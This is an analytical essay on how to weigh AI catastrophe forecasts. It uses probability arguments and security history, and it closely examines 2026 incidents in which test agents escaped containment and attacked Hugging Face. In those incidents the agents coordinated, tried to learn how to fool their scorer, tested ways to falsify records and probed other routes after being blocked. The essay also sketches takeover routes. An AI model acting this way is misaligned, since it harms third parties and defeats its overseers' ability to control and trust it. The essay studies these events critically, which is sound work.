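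A detailed story of AI catastrophe usually has several steps. Suppose that a company trains a system with the wrong goal, its tests fail to reveal this, the system copies itself to outside machines, it acquires the means to do enormous damage, and nobody stops it in time. Give each step an invented and rather generous probability of 80%, assuming the steps before it have happened. Then the chance of the whole story is:

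0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Each step sounds likely, but the whole story has about a one-in-three chance of coming true. If each step had a 50% chance, the story's chance would be about 3%.

Reassuring predictions can also depend on several things all going right. Korman's expectation that people will learn from smaller failures in time depends on four conditions. If each independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 41%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes this sort of outcome, in which a careful plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, seem more likely than an equally probable failure that could happen in many individually unlikely ways.

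A sceptic can also misuse the multiplication by splitting the same story into twenty steps and giving each a probability of 80%, which lowers the result to about 1%. Describing a story in more steps doesn't make it less likely, so each of the twenty steps would need a probability of about 95% to match the original chain. A low probability for one story also doesn't account for other routes to the same disaster. If there were three independent routes, each with a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%.

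In the Istanbul experiment, the forecasters who read about Poland may have learned that an invasion was a plausible route to a diplomatic break. Their higher estimate might then be the better one, and the other group's estimate too low because they hadn't thought of an invasion. This is a reasonable objection, but it can't explain all the results, because people also broke the rule when they saw both statements side by side. In one such test, 58% of 115 students thought that a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The objection does explain how a scenario can be useful in a threat model without being a forecast. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but objected to relying on them to judge how probable it is.

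Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the error considerably. When students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65% gave the narrower group the higher figure. Among students who instead estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made this error, and the share fell to 11% among those who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases can disappear when people think in frequencies. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, examines this claim at length. A security team might therefore ask, "Of 100 companies running this agent, how many will lose a database this year?" The method helps much less with a catastrophe that could happen only once, because there is no group of similar cases to count.

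Fiction also distorts judgement by leaving out uncertainty. Yudkowsky points out that a novelist can't write "I don't know" and has to commit to a single line of events. He parodies the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge (45%). He also measures detail in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. A story with 100 bits of detail is one of about 10³⁰ possible stories, so a person who opens with "Will AI put us in capsules, like in *The Matrix*?" hasn't explained why that story should be considered before the others.

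Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although that may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. So a person who corrects for the influence of films should think the robot war less likely, but might need to think an undramatic disaster *more* likely, rather than discounting every AI threat.

Film plots also affect how people read real events. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) objects to a *New York Times* headline about OpenAI systems "going rogue". He doesn't deny that some of this behaviour is dangerous, but he argues that the phrase evokes a familiar villain and leads readers to blame the machine instead of whoever gave it instructions.

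### "It sounds absurd, so it is improbable"

Most claims that sound absurd are false, and nobody has time to investigate them all. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) accepts that dismissing them is often a sensible shortcut, since the vast majority of objects don't fall upwards, but he describes three situations in which the shortcut fails.

Judging a claim by how strange it sounds fails when someone knows the underlying laws. A person who can calculate the forces on a helium balloon should trust the calculation, however odd a rising object seems. More generally, this test fails when people let a feeling of strangeness override abstract evidence, such as the results of studies. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and says that monkeys turning into humans is too absurd to consider further. The test also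 fails when the familiar pattern is changing, as the surface features of society usually do over fifty years. In 1913 the American inventor Lee de Forest faced accusations of fraud for telling investors that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic.

Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that anything can happen. As far as anyone knows, he writes, none of the events of the twentieth century that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. (A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists saved the law by counting mass as a form of energy.)

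He goes further, though, and claims that over the last few centuries people who cried "Absurd!" about the future did worse than if they had said "I don't know". Another commenter doubted this because things that once looked absurd and then happened are a highly selected sample. The commenter also recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half turned out to be right or nearly right.

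A little arithmetic shows what Yudkowsky's claim would require. Suppose a sceptic calls ten claims absurd, by which he means that each has a 1% chance, and one of them comes true. The probability he gave to what actually happened is:

0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.009

Somebody who had given each claim 10% would have scored 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039, about four times better, so the sceptic was overconfident. But somebody who answered "I don't know" to every claim, meaning 50%, would have scored 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, about nine times worse than the sceptic. On these assumptions, calling claims absurd does worse than saying "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of the dismissed claims come true. If "absurd" means one chance in a million, the threshold drops to about 5%. Nobody has counted how many dismissed claims came true, so Yudkowsky's historical claim is unproven. It is safer to conclude that a feeling of absurdity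 justifies a low probability but hardly ever a tiny one.

The feeling that catastrophic AI threats sound like fiction comes mostly from experience of machines that couldn't plan, write software or break into companies, which is a poor guide to machines that can. Discounting that feeling removes an objection to the catastrophic scenarios, but anyone who believes in them still has to give reasons.

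### Warnings that came true

Security people often answer the charge of science fiction by listing warnings that once sounded far-fetched. A favourite example comes from a lecture published in 1984 by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described an attack on a *compiler*, the program that turns the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs.

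Thompson alters the compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password of his own. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code would spot that, so he also makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. Then he compiles the compiler once and deletes his changes from the source. Neither program's source code now shows any sign of the changes, but every compiler built with the altered one still contains them. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't write, however carefully they read it.

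Later attackers did similar things. In 2015 criminals circulated a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. The copy put malicious code into the apps that developers made with it. In 2020 intruders broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build its network software and changed the product there, without altering the stored source code. About 18,000 organisations installed the altered software, according to grahamg in *the compiler that lies to you pt1*. Schneier (2021), in *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion*, immediately saw the resemblance to Thompson's lecture. The intruders had added safeguards so that their changes wouldn't make the build fail and alert the developers.

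Thompson's warning was impressively accurate, with two qualifications. The later attacks came through the tools that build software, as he warned, but neither is known to have used his cleverest step, the compiler that reinfects its own successors. Also, his attack was hardly speculative. CNCF's *"Unix Support Group" event*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, reports from secondary sources that someone slipped a doctored compiler to a group at Bell Labs in June 1975. If so, the threat had been demonstrated years before the lecture, and it is generous to call it a vindication of science fiction.

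In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager uses a modem to dial telephone numbers until a computer answers, gets into a military system and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan saw it at Camp David that June and a few days later asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

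Kaplan also found that the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who had been warning about the security of networked computers since 1967. The film therefore dramatised an expert's argument, which may be why it held up when Vessey looked into it. Only its opening has come true, however. Outsiders did get into government computers over telephone lines, but no computer has yet acted on its own to start a war. The response also had a drawback, because the directive gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, so much influence over civilian computers that Congress passed a law in 1987 to reduce it.

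In the 1990s, a Boston hacker group called the L0pht quoted Microsoft on its website as calling a vulnerability "completely theoretical", and followed the quote with the motto "Making the theoretical practical since 1992." The group published tools that proved its points, including one that cracked Windows passwords. This approach works well for threats small enough to demonstrate. But in May 1998 members of the group also told a Senate committee that they could make the internet unusable in 30 minutes. They never tried, for obvious reasons, and nobody else has done it in the decades since.

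### Warnings that haven't

Warnings that don't come true are easier to forget. Warnings of an "electronic" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor date from 1991. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of one that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. The worst real cyberattacks have fallen well short of that. In December 2015 hackers cut power to roughly 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2017 NotPetya, destructive software that Western governments blamed on the Russian military, did about $10 billion of damage around the world, a tenth of the $100 billion at which an AI threat counts as catastrophic.

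In 1991 a committee of the US National Research Council suggested that future terrorists might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. No terrorist group is known to have caused mass deaths by hacking, while several have done so with bombs, guns and lorries. Large attacks on computers have come mainly from governments and criminals who want money.

Neither warning came with a deadline, so both remain open, as does the question of whether anyone will build a quantum computer that could break today's encryption. But the people who gave the warnings usually spoke as if the danger was near, and they were wrong about that.

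The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Common estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Engineers credited the repairs, while sceptics said there had never been much of a problem to fix.

The quiet New Year in 2000 can't settle whether the Y2K bug was dangerous, because both sides expected one. Suppose the chance of a quiet day was 90% if the bug was dangerous and the repairs were good, and 99% if it was never dangerous. A quiet day would then be only 1.1 times as likely if the bug was never dangerous, so it should hardly move an undecided person. Countries that did little to prepare are a better test. Some that spent far less also had few failures, which counts against the direst predictions.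 However, those countries depended less on computers, and many of their organisations used packaged software that the manufacturers had already repaired.

The faults themselves are better evidence. Engineers who set test machines' clocks forward before 2000 could see programs fail, and some faults remained when the year changed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The Y2K bug was real, though people still dispute how much damage it would have done without repairs. An AI developer who wants to avoid the same argument later should record which failures its controls caught, because the absence of a catastrophe won't show whether the controls were necessary.

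### Why a list of hits gives no base rate

A *base rate* is the share of cases of some kind that turn out a certain way. To learn how often far-fetched security threats come true, one would need:

base rate = far-fetched threats that came true ÷ all far-fetched threats that people raised

Thompson's compiler, *WarGames* and the L0pht's password cracker were warnings that sounded like fiction and turned out to be right, but they don't give a base rate, because nobody knows how many such warnings there have been in total. Ten correct warnings out of 40 would be a rate of 25%, high enough to justify every security team reading science fiction. Ten out of 10,000 would be 0.1%.

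Both sides of the dispute rely on selected examples. People retell the predictions that came true because they make good stories, and forget most of those that didn't. A sceptic's list of failed "cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings also leaves out the warnings that proved right. Whether a prediction came true can also depend on how the threat is described. *WarGames* counts as a hit if the threat was "a stranger gets into a government computer", but as a miss or an open case if it was "a computer nearly starts a nuclear war".

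Researchers could better estimate how often warnings come true by taking a complete set of old ones, such as every attack in the proceedings of one 1995 security conference, and checking what became of each. That rate would still apply mainly to attacks that security researchers propose, which tend to come with a mechanism and often a demonstration. The successful predictions people usually cite also involve stolen data, altered software and weak passwords, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone correctly predicts a new way of killing a million people.

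### Schneier's own forecast

In April 2021, Schneier predicted in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that AI would find vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems as well as in software, and exploit them at unprecedented speed and scale. At the RSA security conference that year, he said that a world full of AI hackers was still science fiction, but "not stupid science fiction", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC*.

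Schneier had reasons for the second half of that phrase. He defined a *hack* as something a system's rules permit but its designers neither expected nor wanted, which covers tax loopholes as well as software flaws. He then pointed to *reward hacking*, which is much the same as what he now calls genie behaviour. In a simulated football match, an AI player learned to kick the ball out of play so that the opposing goalkeeper had to throw it in and leave the goal undefended. In another simulation, a creature had to cross a distant finishing line, and the program made it very tall so that it could fall across the line. In *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), he said that his forecast didn't depend on a singularity, intelligent androids, evil intent or a major breakthrough.

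At the time, the best evidence against Schneier was that AI systems were poor hackers. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reported that Mayhem, the winner of a US government contest between hacking programs, had lost badly in a similar contest against people. Schneier wouldn't say when AI hackers would arrive, but he thought they would come sooner than anyone expected.

He turned out to be right about software within about five years. In June 2025 an AI system from XBOW reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a site where people report security flaws for money. That October, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents were now hacking computers and improving "faster than most of us expected". In April 2026 Schneier and Barath Raghavan described how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in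 operating systems and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. The breach of Hugging Face in July matched his stranger prediction, that an AI would hack a system on its own, without malice, to complete a task.

Schneier looked back on his forecast the following month in a talk to hackers in Las Vegas, which he published as an essay in November. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, reports that he is seeing AI hacking "more and more, especially in the past year". But he still writes mainly in the future tense about AI hacking tax codes, financial regulations and politics. He worries more about unintended hacks of these systems because people might never know they had happened. That may be true, but it makes this part of the forecast hard to check, since he would also expect to find no such hacks if they were happening unnoticed.

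His assumption about breakthroughs is debatable too. The football player and the tall creature came from an earlier kind of AI, while the systems that now hack companies rely on large language models, which improved enormously after he wrote. He could call this steady progress on technology that existed in 2021, though a critic could say he predicted the outcome correctly but underestimated how much new technology it would require. He also predicted that AI would eventually help defenders more than attackers, once software makers used it to find and fix flaws before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC* (2022). It is not yet clear whether he was right. He expected a dangerous period first, while old, unrepaired software stayed in use. In 2025 he and his co-authors warned that the balance could tip completely towards attackers unless new kinds of AI defence appeared, and they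 called their own ideas about those defences "speculations".

One successful forecast by one expert doesn't establish a base rate either, especially when he is the one citing it. It is more useful as an example of speculation that others could examine at the time. Schneier named a mechanism, showed small instances of it and listed what he wasn't assuming, so a reader in 2021 could have asked whether the mechanism would still operate in more capable systems.

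### Fiction writers in defence planning

Governments have sometimes deliberately drawn on fiction. The US Department of Homeland Security spent a day with science fiction writers, which Schneier called embarrassing. The official commission on the September 11 attacks had encouraged this kind of thing in 2004, when it listed imagination first among the government's failures and recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" the use of imagination.

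Schneier disagrees with that diagnosis. In a 2019 post he blamed the attacks on failures of central coordination and local control within the FBI, and on some luck for the attackers. He was more positive about a conference the department held in 2009, where writers helped officials think differently about security in general instead of inventing attacks. When the French army announced its own team of science fiction writers, he agreed that their creativity would help with brainstorming, but wanted people who know the science and technology to stay in charge.

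A detail in the commission's report supports him. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, had worried before 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, and told the commission he owed the idea more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. Even so, airport security and air defences were not ready for such an attack. With *WarGames*, by contrast, the president asked a general to find out whether the weakness existed, and the general had the staff to do so.

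The French team, Red Team Défense, worked with the defence ministry for several years and published some of its scenarios, including one about a pirate nation made up partly of people displaced by climate change. Other scenarios stayed secret, which makes the project harder for outsiders to judge. There seems to be no published evidence that either the French or the American exercise improved a plan. Participants may well have come away with new ideas, but the conjunction experiments give a reason for caution, because professional storytellers are particularly good at making an unlikely chain of events feel likely.

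A defence ministry could test the idea fairly cheaply by giving half of its planning teams a novelist and the other half an extra engineer. Every team would list weaknesses in the same system, and specialists who didn't know which team wrote which list would check how many of the weaknesses were real.

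## What the AI incidents of 2026 prove and do not prove

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Until then, the public knew of such attacks only from forecasts and films. People who had argued for years about whether they were plausible now had a real case, but disagreed about what it proved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. Its staff had recorded more than 17,000 actions by an automated attacker that moved through several internal systems over a weekend and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They found no tampering with the public models the company hosts. They didn't yet know which AI model was responsible for the attack.

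Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own agents had carried out the attack. Its researchers had been measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they obtained both, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

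According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Agents then gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research machines. OpenAI noticed something wrong on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release.

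The figures for the agents' collaboration come from outside OpenAI. Three people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous behaviour in AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

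*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was less independent than its title suggests. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the period covered was short. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR admits it can't rule out that their analysis was misleading. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report blamed OpenAI for the terms of the investigation and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates plane crashes.

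Even so, the basic facts are well established. Hugging Face recorded the intrusion before anyone had publicly said whose agents were responsible, and its records matched OpenAI's when the two companies compared them.

### What the agents were looking for

According to the early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which reached this conclusion. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

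METR later found, however, that by the time of the attack the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would check whether they had found each answer by the permitted method. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents did this "for no improvement on evaluation score". The same post calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, so the accounts OpenAI and METR gave on the same day differ in emphasis. METR's account is probably the better guide to the motive. Hugging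 Face could see only what the agents did, whereas METR had the agents' messages and their written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a task.

An AI agent that learns to fool an automatic scorer could cheat on every task that scorer grades, not just one. This worries AI safety researchers because developers rely on automatic scoring to train their models and to judge whether they are safe. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents ran small tests of a way to falsify their own records. In the cases METR saw, though, the agents always reasoned about deceiving the scorer and never about deceiving people.

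### Later disclosures

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own systems and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to DT Next. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) adds Meta to the companies whose agents reached outside systems from a test. In a comparable case involving Google's models, agents run by an outside research company, Trajectory Labs, probed a real website in October, according to AndreyEx's Russian-language report *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

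In early October, OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). On 18 November, it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reported that OpenAI suspected the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

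Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many times agents ran without one. Cross reports a more useful figure from a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%.

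### Warning shot or negligence

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told a DT Next columnist that it was, in a sense, "GPT's first felony", because the agents had acted on their own initiative and a person who did the same would be severely punished. He wants a global agreement to slow AI development until researchers know how to make AI care about people.

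SentinelOne researcher Guerrero-Saade sees the hack as negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. Considerable evidence supports his view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing the same, and the people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that wasn't running on these tests. The company later estimated that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

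California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the same view when he sued OpenAI in November. He called the incident "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of testing a dangerous product without proper oversight (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Negligence, which people usually offer as a reason to be less alarmed, is hard to reconcile with the view that rogue agents are science fiction, because a company can't be negligent for failing to prevent something that couldn't happen. Anyone who calls the breach foreseeable is saying that a competent team would have had escaping agents in its threat model. Negligence does undermine the idea that the agents defeated a company that was guarding against them properly. This case doesn't show how the same agents would have fared against better defences, or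 how many other companies are equally careless.

### Rewards, marketing and genies

Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told the same reporters that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", and that they communicated because they had been rewarded for communicating. OpenAI's investigation partly confirms this. Cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during the main model's training, and at least some of the cheating earned a reward. OpenAI thinks the messaging grew out of exercises in which it had trained agents to work together.

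But an AI can be trained to do something without being told to do it. The test instructions allowed only one method for each problem, and METR found agents noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task before they joined it. A system whose training rewarded something its makers didn't intend is close to the standard description of a misaligned AI. Misra's explanation is therefore compatible with the one that worries Soares, although Misra draws a calmer conclusion.

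The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, advised its readers not to panic. Its diary entry *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written soon after OpenAI's first statement, called the techniques "mundane". It said practitioners had seen exposed credentials and unknown software flaws many times, but agents combining them without supervision was new. The entry also warned that a company benefits from a story about how powerful its product is, so readers should treat this one as marketing until someone corroborated it.

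That was sensible advice in July. METR has since examined about 1,300 transcripts, and a lawsuit is an expensive result for a publicity campaign. The diary's caution still applies to claims that rest on OpenAI's word alone. For example, OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for customers. If that is right, the July agents say little about the products people use every day, but METR was not asked to check how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. (The diary also repeated the early account of the motive, in which the agents were after an answer key.)

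In July, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) treated the breach as genie behaviour and proposed that the industry measure such behaviour. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) defines the quantity to measure as the distance between what someone asks an AI to do and the unspoken assumptions about how it should do it. Companies already compete on benchmarks that measure what a model can do, so a public score for doing what the user meant might make them compete on that too.

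The proposal is good, but METR's August findings don't fit the genie comparison very well. The agents had written instructions to use the permitted method, so they ignored an explicit rule as well as an unspoken assumption. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others, which a genie that took its wish literally wouldn't do. A useful measure would have to test agents in groups, because an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently when others send it requests.

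### Grading the catastrophic argument

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe on its own has roughly six steps. The incidents of 2026 provide much more evidence for some steps than for others.

| Step | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acts outside its instructions | Observed | Agents attacked Hugging Face although their task allowed only one method |
| Gets past its limits | Observed | Agents reached outside systems from a test meant to be closed |
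| Coordinates with other agents | Observed | About 700 agents worked on the same attack |
| Persists against efforts to stop it | Demonstrated for blocked access, argued for shutdown | Agents in an October experiment looked for new routes after a block |
| Gains lasting power | Argued | Agents held administrator access at OpenAI, but only briefly |
| Causes mass harm | Argued | No incident has come near a million deaths or $100 billion in losses |

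The agents did coordinate, but clumsily. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and only a small share of them used the message board. Some that found it refused to take part in the attack, which one called "clearly unethical". But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in.

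The best evidence of persistence comes from the Trajectory Labs experiment. The researchers asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the real set of problems. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. When direct access was blocked, they tried other routes. Because the agents had been told to persist, the experiment shows less about what agents do without such orders. Epoch AI also couldn't confirm independently which model the agents used.

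Getting round a block is also much easier than surviving a shutdown. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It found one overlooked copy on 29 July. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents waited, or told the others that their credentials no longer worked. However, some of the earlier agents' work outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, though no agent seems to have planned this.

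Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, including the agents' takeover of OpenAI's machines. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for days, partly because it hadn't noticed them, but it did stop them. Russell's description is fair if a temporary loss counts. To gain lasting power, agents would have to keep control after people had noticed and tried to take it back.

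Experts disagree about how that could happen. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, imagines a system that moves to rented computers, where nobody knows to turn it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls such an escape "completely unrealistic" at present because the best models need enormous data centres and few places could host them.

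In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes a route that doesn't require an escape. She suggests that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. More capable models would later join them, and the company would hand over more and more of its work to those models. Eventually governments and armies might depend on systems that the hidden operation controlled. Thickstun's objection doesn't apply, since the company would be supplying the data centre. But the company's staff would have to miss or tolerate the operation through several generations of models. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of setting up the hidden operation within about six months of her August post. This first step can be checked if the companies look for it and publish what they find.

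Mass harm is the least supported step. Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet, with damage estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. That would pass the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. A faulty software update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, which shows that a failure in one widely used program can spread. But that was a supplier's mistake, and nobody was trying to stop the repairs. How much damage agents could do while people fought back is still disputed.

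### What each side should concede

Sceptics can no longer call it science fiction for agents to act outside their instructions, escape a test and work together. The argument that engineers can just unplug the machine also looks weaker, because that works only if somebody notices the system misbehaving, and here the victim noticed first. Some readers of Cotra's post reasonably asked why OpenAI hadn't used a computer with no connection to anything else, but OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents well enough.

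Sceptics can keep most of their other arguments. Ordinary security work could probably have stopped the attack, and the agents wrote down their deceptions in text that OpenAI could read. The agents also spent days attacking another company because they were wrong about how their test was marked. The breach supports Korman's expectation that smaller failures will come before large ones, but it is less clear that the industry has learned from this one.

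People alarmed by the incidents often move from what agents did to what agents could do next without distinguishing the two. A week after the disclosure, McGee wrote in *Here Comes 'Death by AI'* (2026) that the world was getting close to an agent capable of "evading or eliminating" the people in its way. The incident is good evidence for "evading" but no evidence for "eliminating", because killing people would require means that a test of software flaws doesn't involve.

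Cotra's judgement is more careful but also goes beyond the facts. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She is describing how much worse the behaviour had become in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean that a takeover is now about as likely as not, but that doesn't follow.

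A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that before July somebody gave each of the first four steps in the table a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and gave lasting power and mass harm 10% each. The chance of the whole chain was:

0.5⁴ × 0.1² = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

After July the first three steps are certain, so the chance becomes:

0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, or 1 in 200

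Half of the steps in the chain have happened, so the catastrophe is now eight times as likely. It is still unlikely, because the hardest steps remain. This calculation may also overstate the risk, since agents that can get out of a poorly monitored test might not get past the defences they would meet later.

Fear of AI can also lead people to suspect it in events that have nothing to do with it. In November, after unrelated failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a contact in the technology business thought superintelligence might be responsible. Microsoft traced its outage to network capacity, the aviation failure followed the installation of a router, and JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug. Officials and the companies found no evidence of malicious activity.

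### Why one breach can leave both sides where they were

Both camps said the breach proved them right. They can both say so honestly, because an event is evidence for a claim only if it was more likely to happen if the claim is true than if it is false. As with the laboratories' warnings, the test is to multiply the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the event if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false.

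A break-in at a company by AI agents is only weak evidence that AI is on course to cause a catastrophe. Someone who believes a catastrophe is coming might have put the chance of such a break-in by the end of 2026 at 90%. A sceptic might have put it at 80% even with no catastrophe on the way, because companies are careless and models had become good at hacking. The break-in therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. A sceptic who began with a 1% chance of catastrophe moves to 1.1%, and a believer who began at 50% moves to 53%, so neither has any reason to change sides.

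Schneier is a real example of such a sceptic. He predicted in 2021 that AI systems would hack without malice or orders, and he doesn't expect AI to cause human extinction. Hugging Face, before it knew who was responsible, wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

The result is different for someone who had given such a breach only a 5% chance if no catastrophe was coming. His ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and his estimate should rise from 1% to about 15%. He could avoid this update by insisting afterwards that he had expected the breach all along. People can easily misremember what they expected, so written forecasts are much better evidence than recollections.

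Details of an incident can also have their own likelihood ratios. Cotra expected something much smaller before the investigation, and was surprised by the number of agents, the amount of messaging, and the agents' aims, willingness to help one another and attempts to alter records. If a believer in catastrophe expected these details more than a sceptic did, they are evidence for the believer's view. By the same reasoning, the refusals by some agents and the ease with which OpenAI eventually shut the rest down are evidence for the sceptic's view.

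The breach was also strong evidence that OpenAI's containment was weak in July, because a company with weak containment is much more likely than one with reliable containment to let its agents attack a third party for days without noticing. Even people who disagree completely about extinction should therefore trust that containment much less than they did before, and ask for proof that it has since improved.

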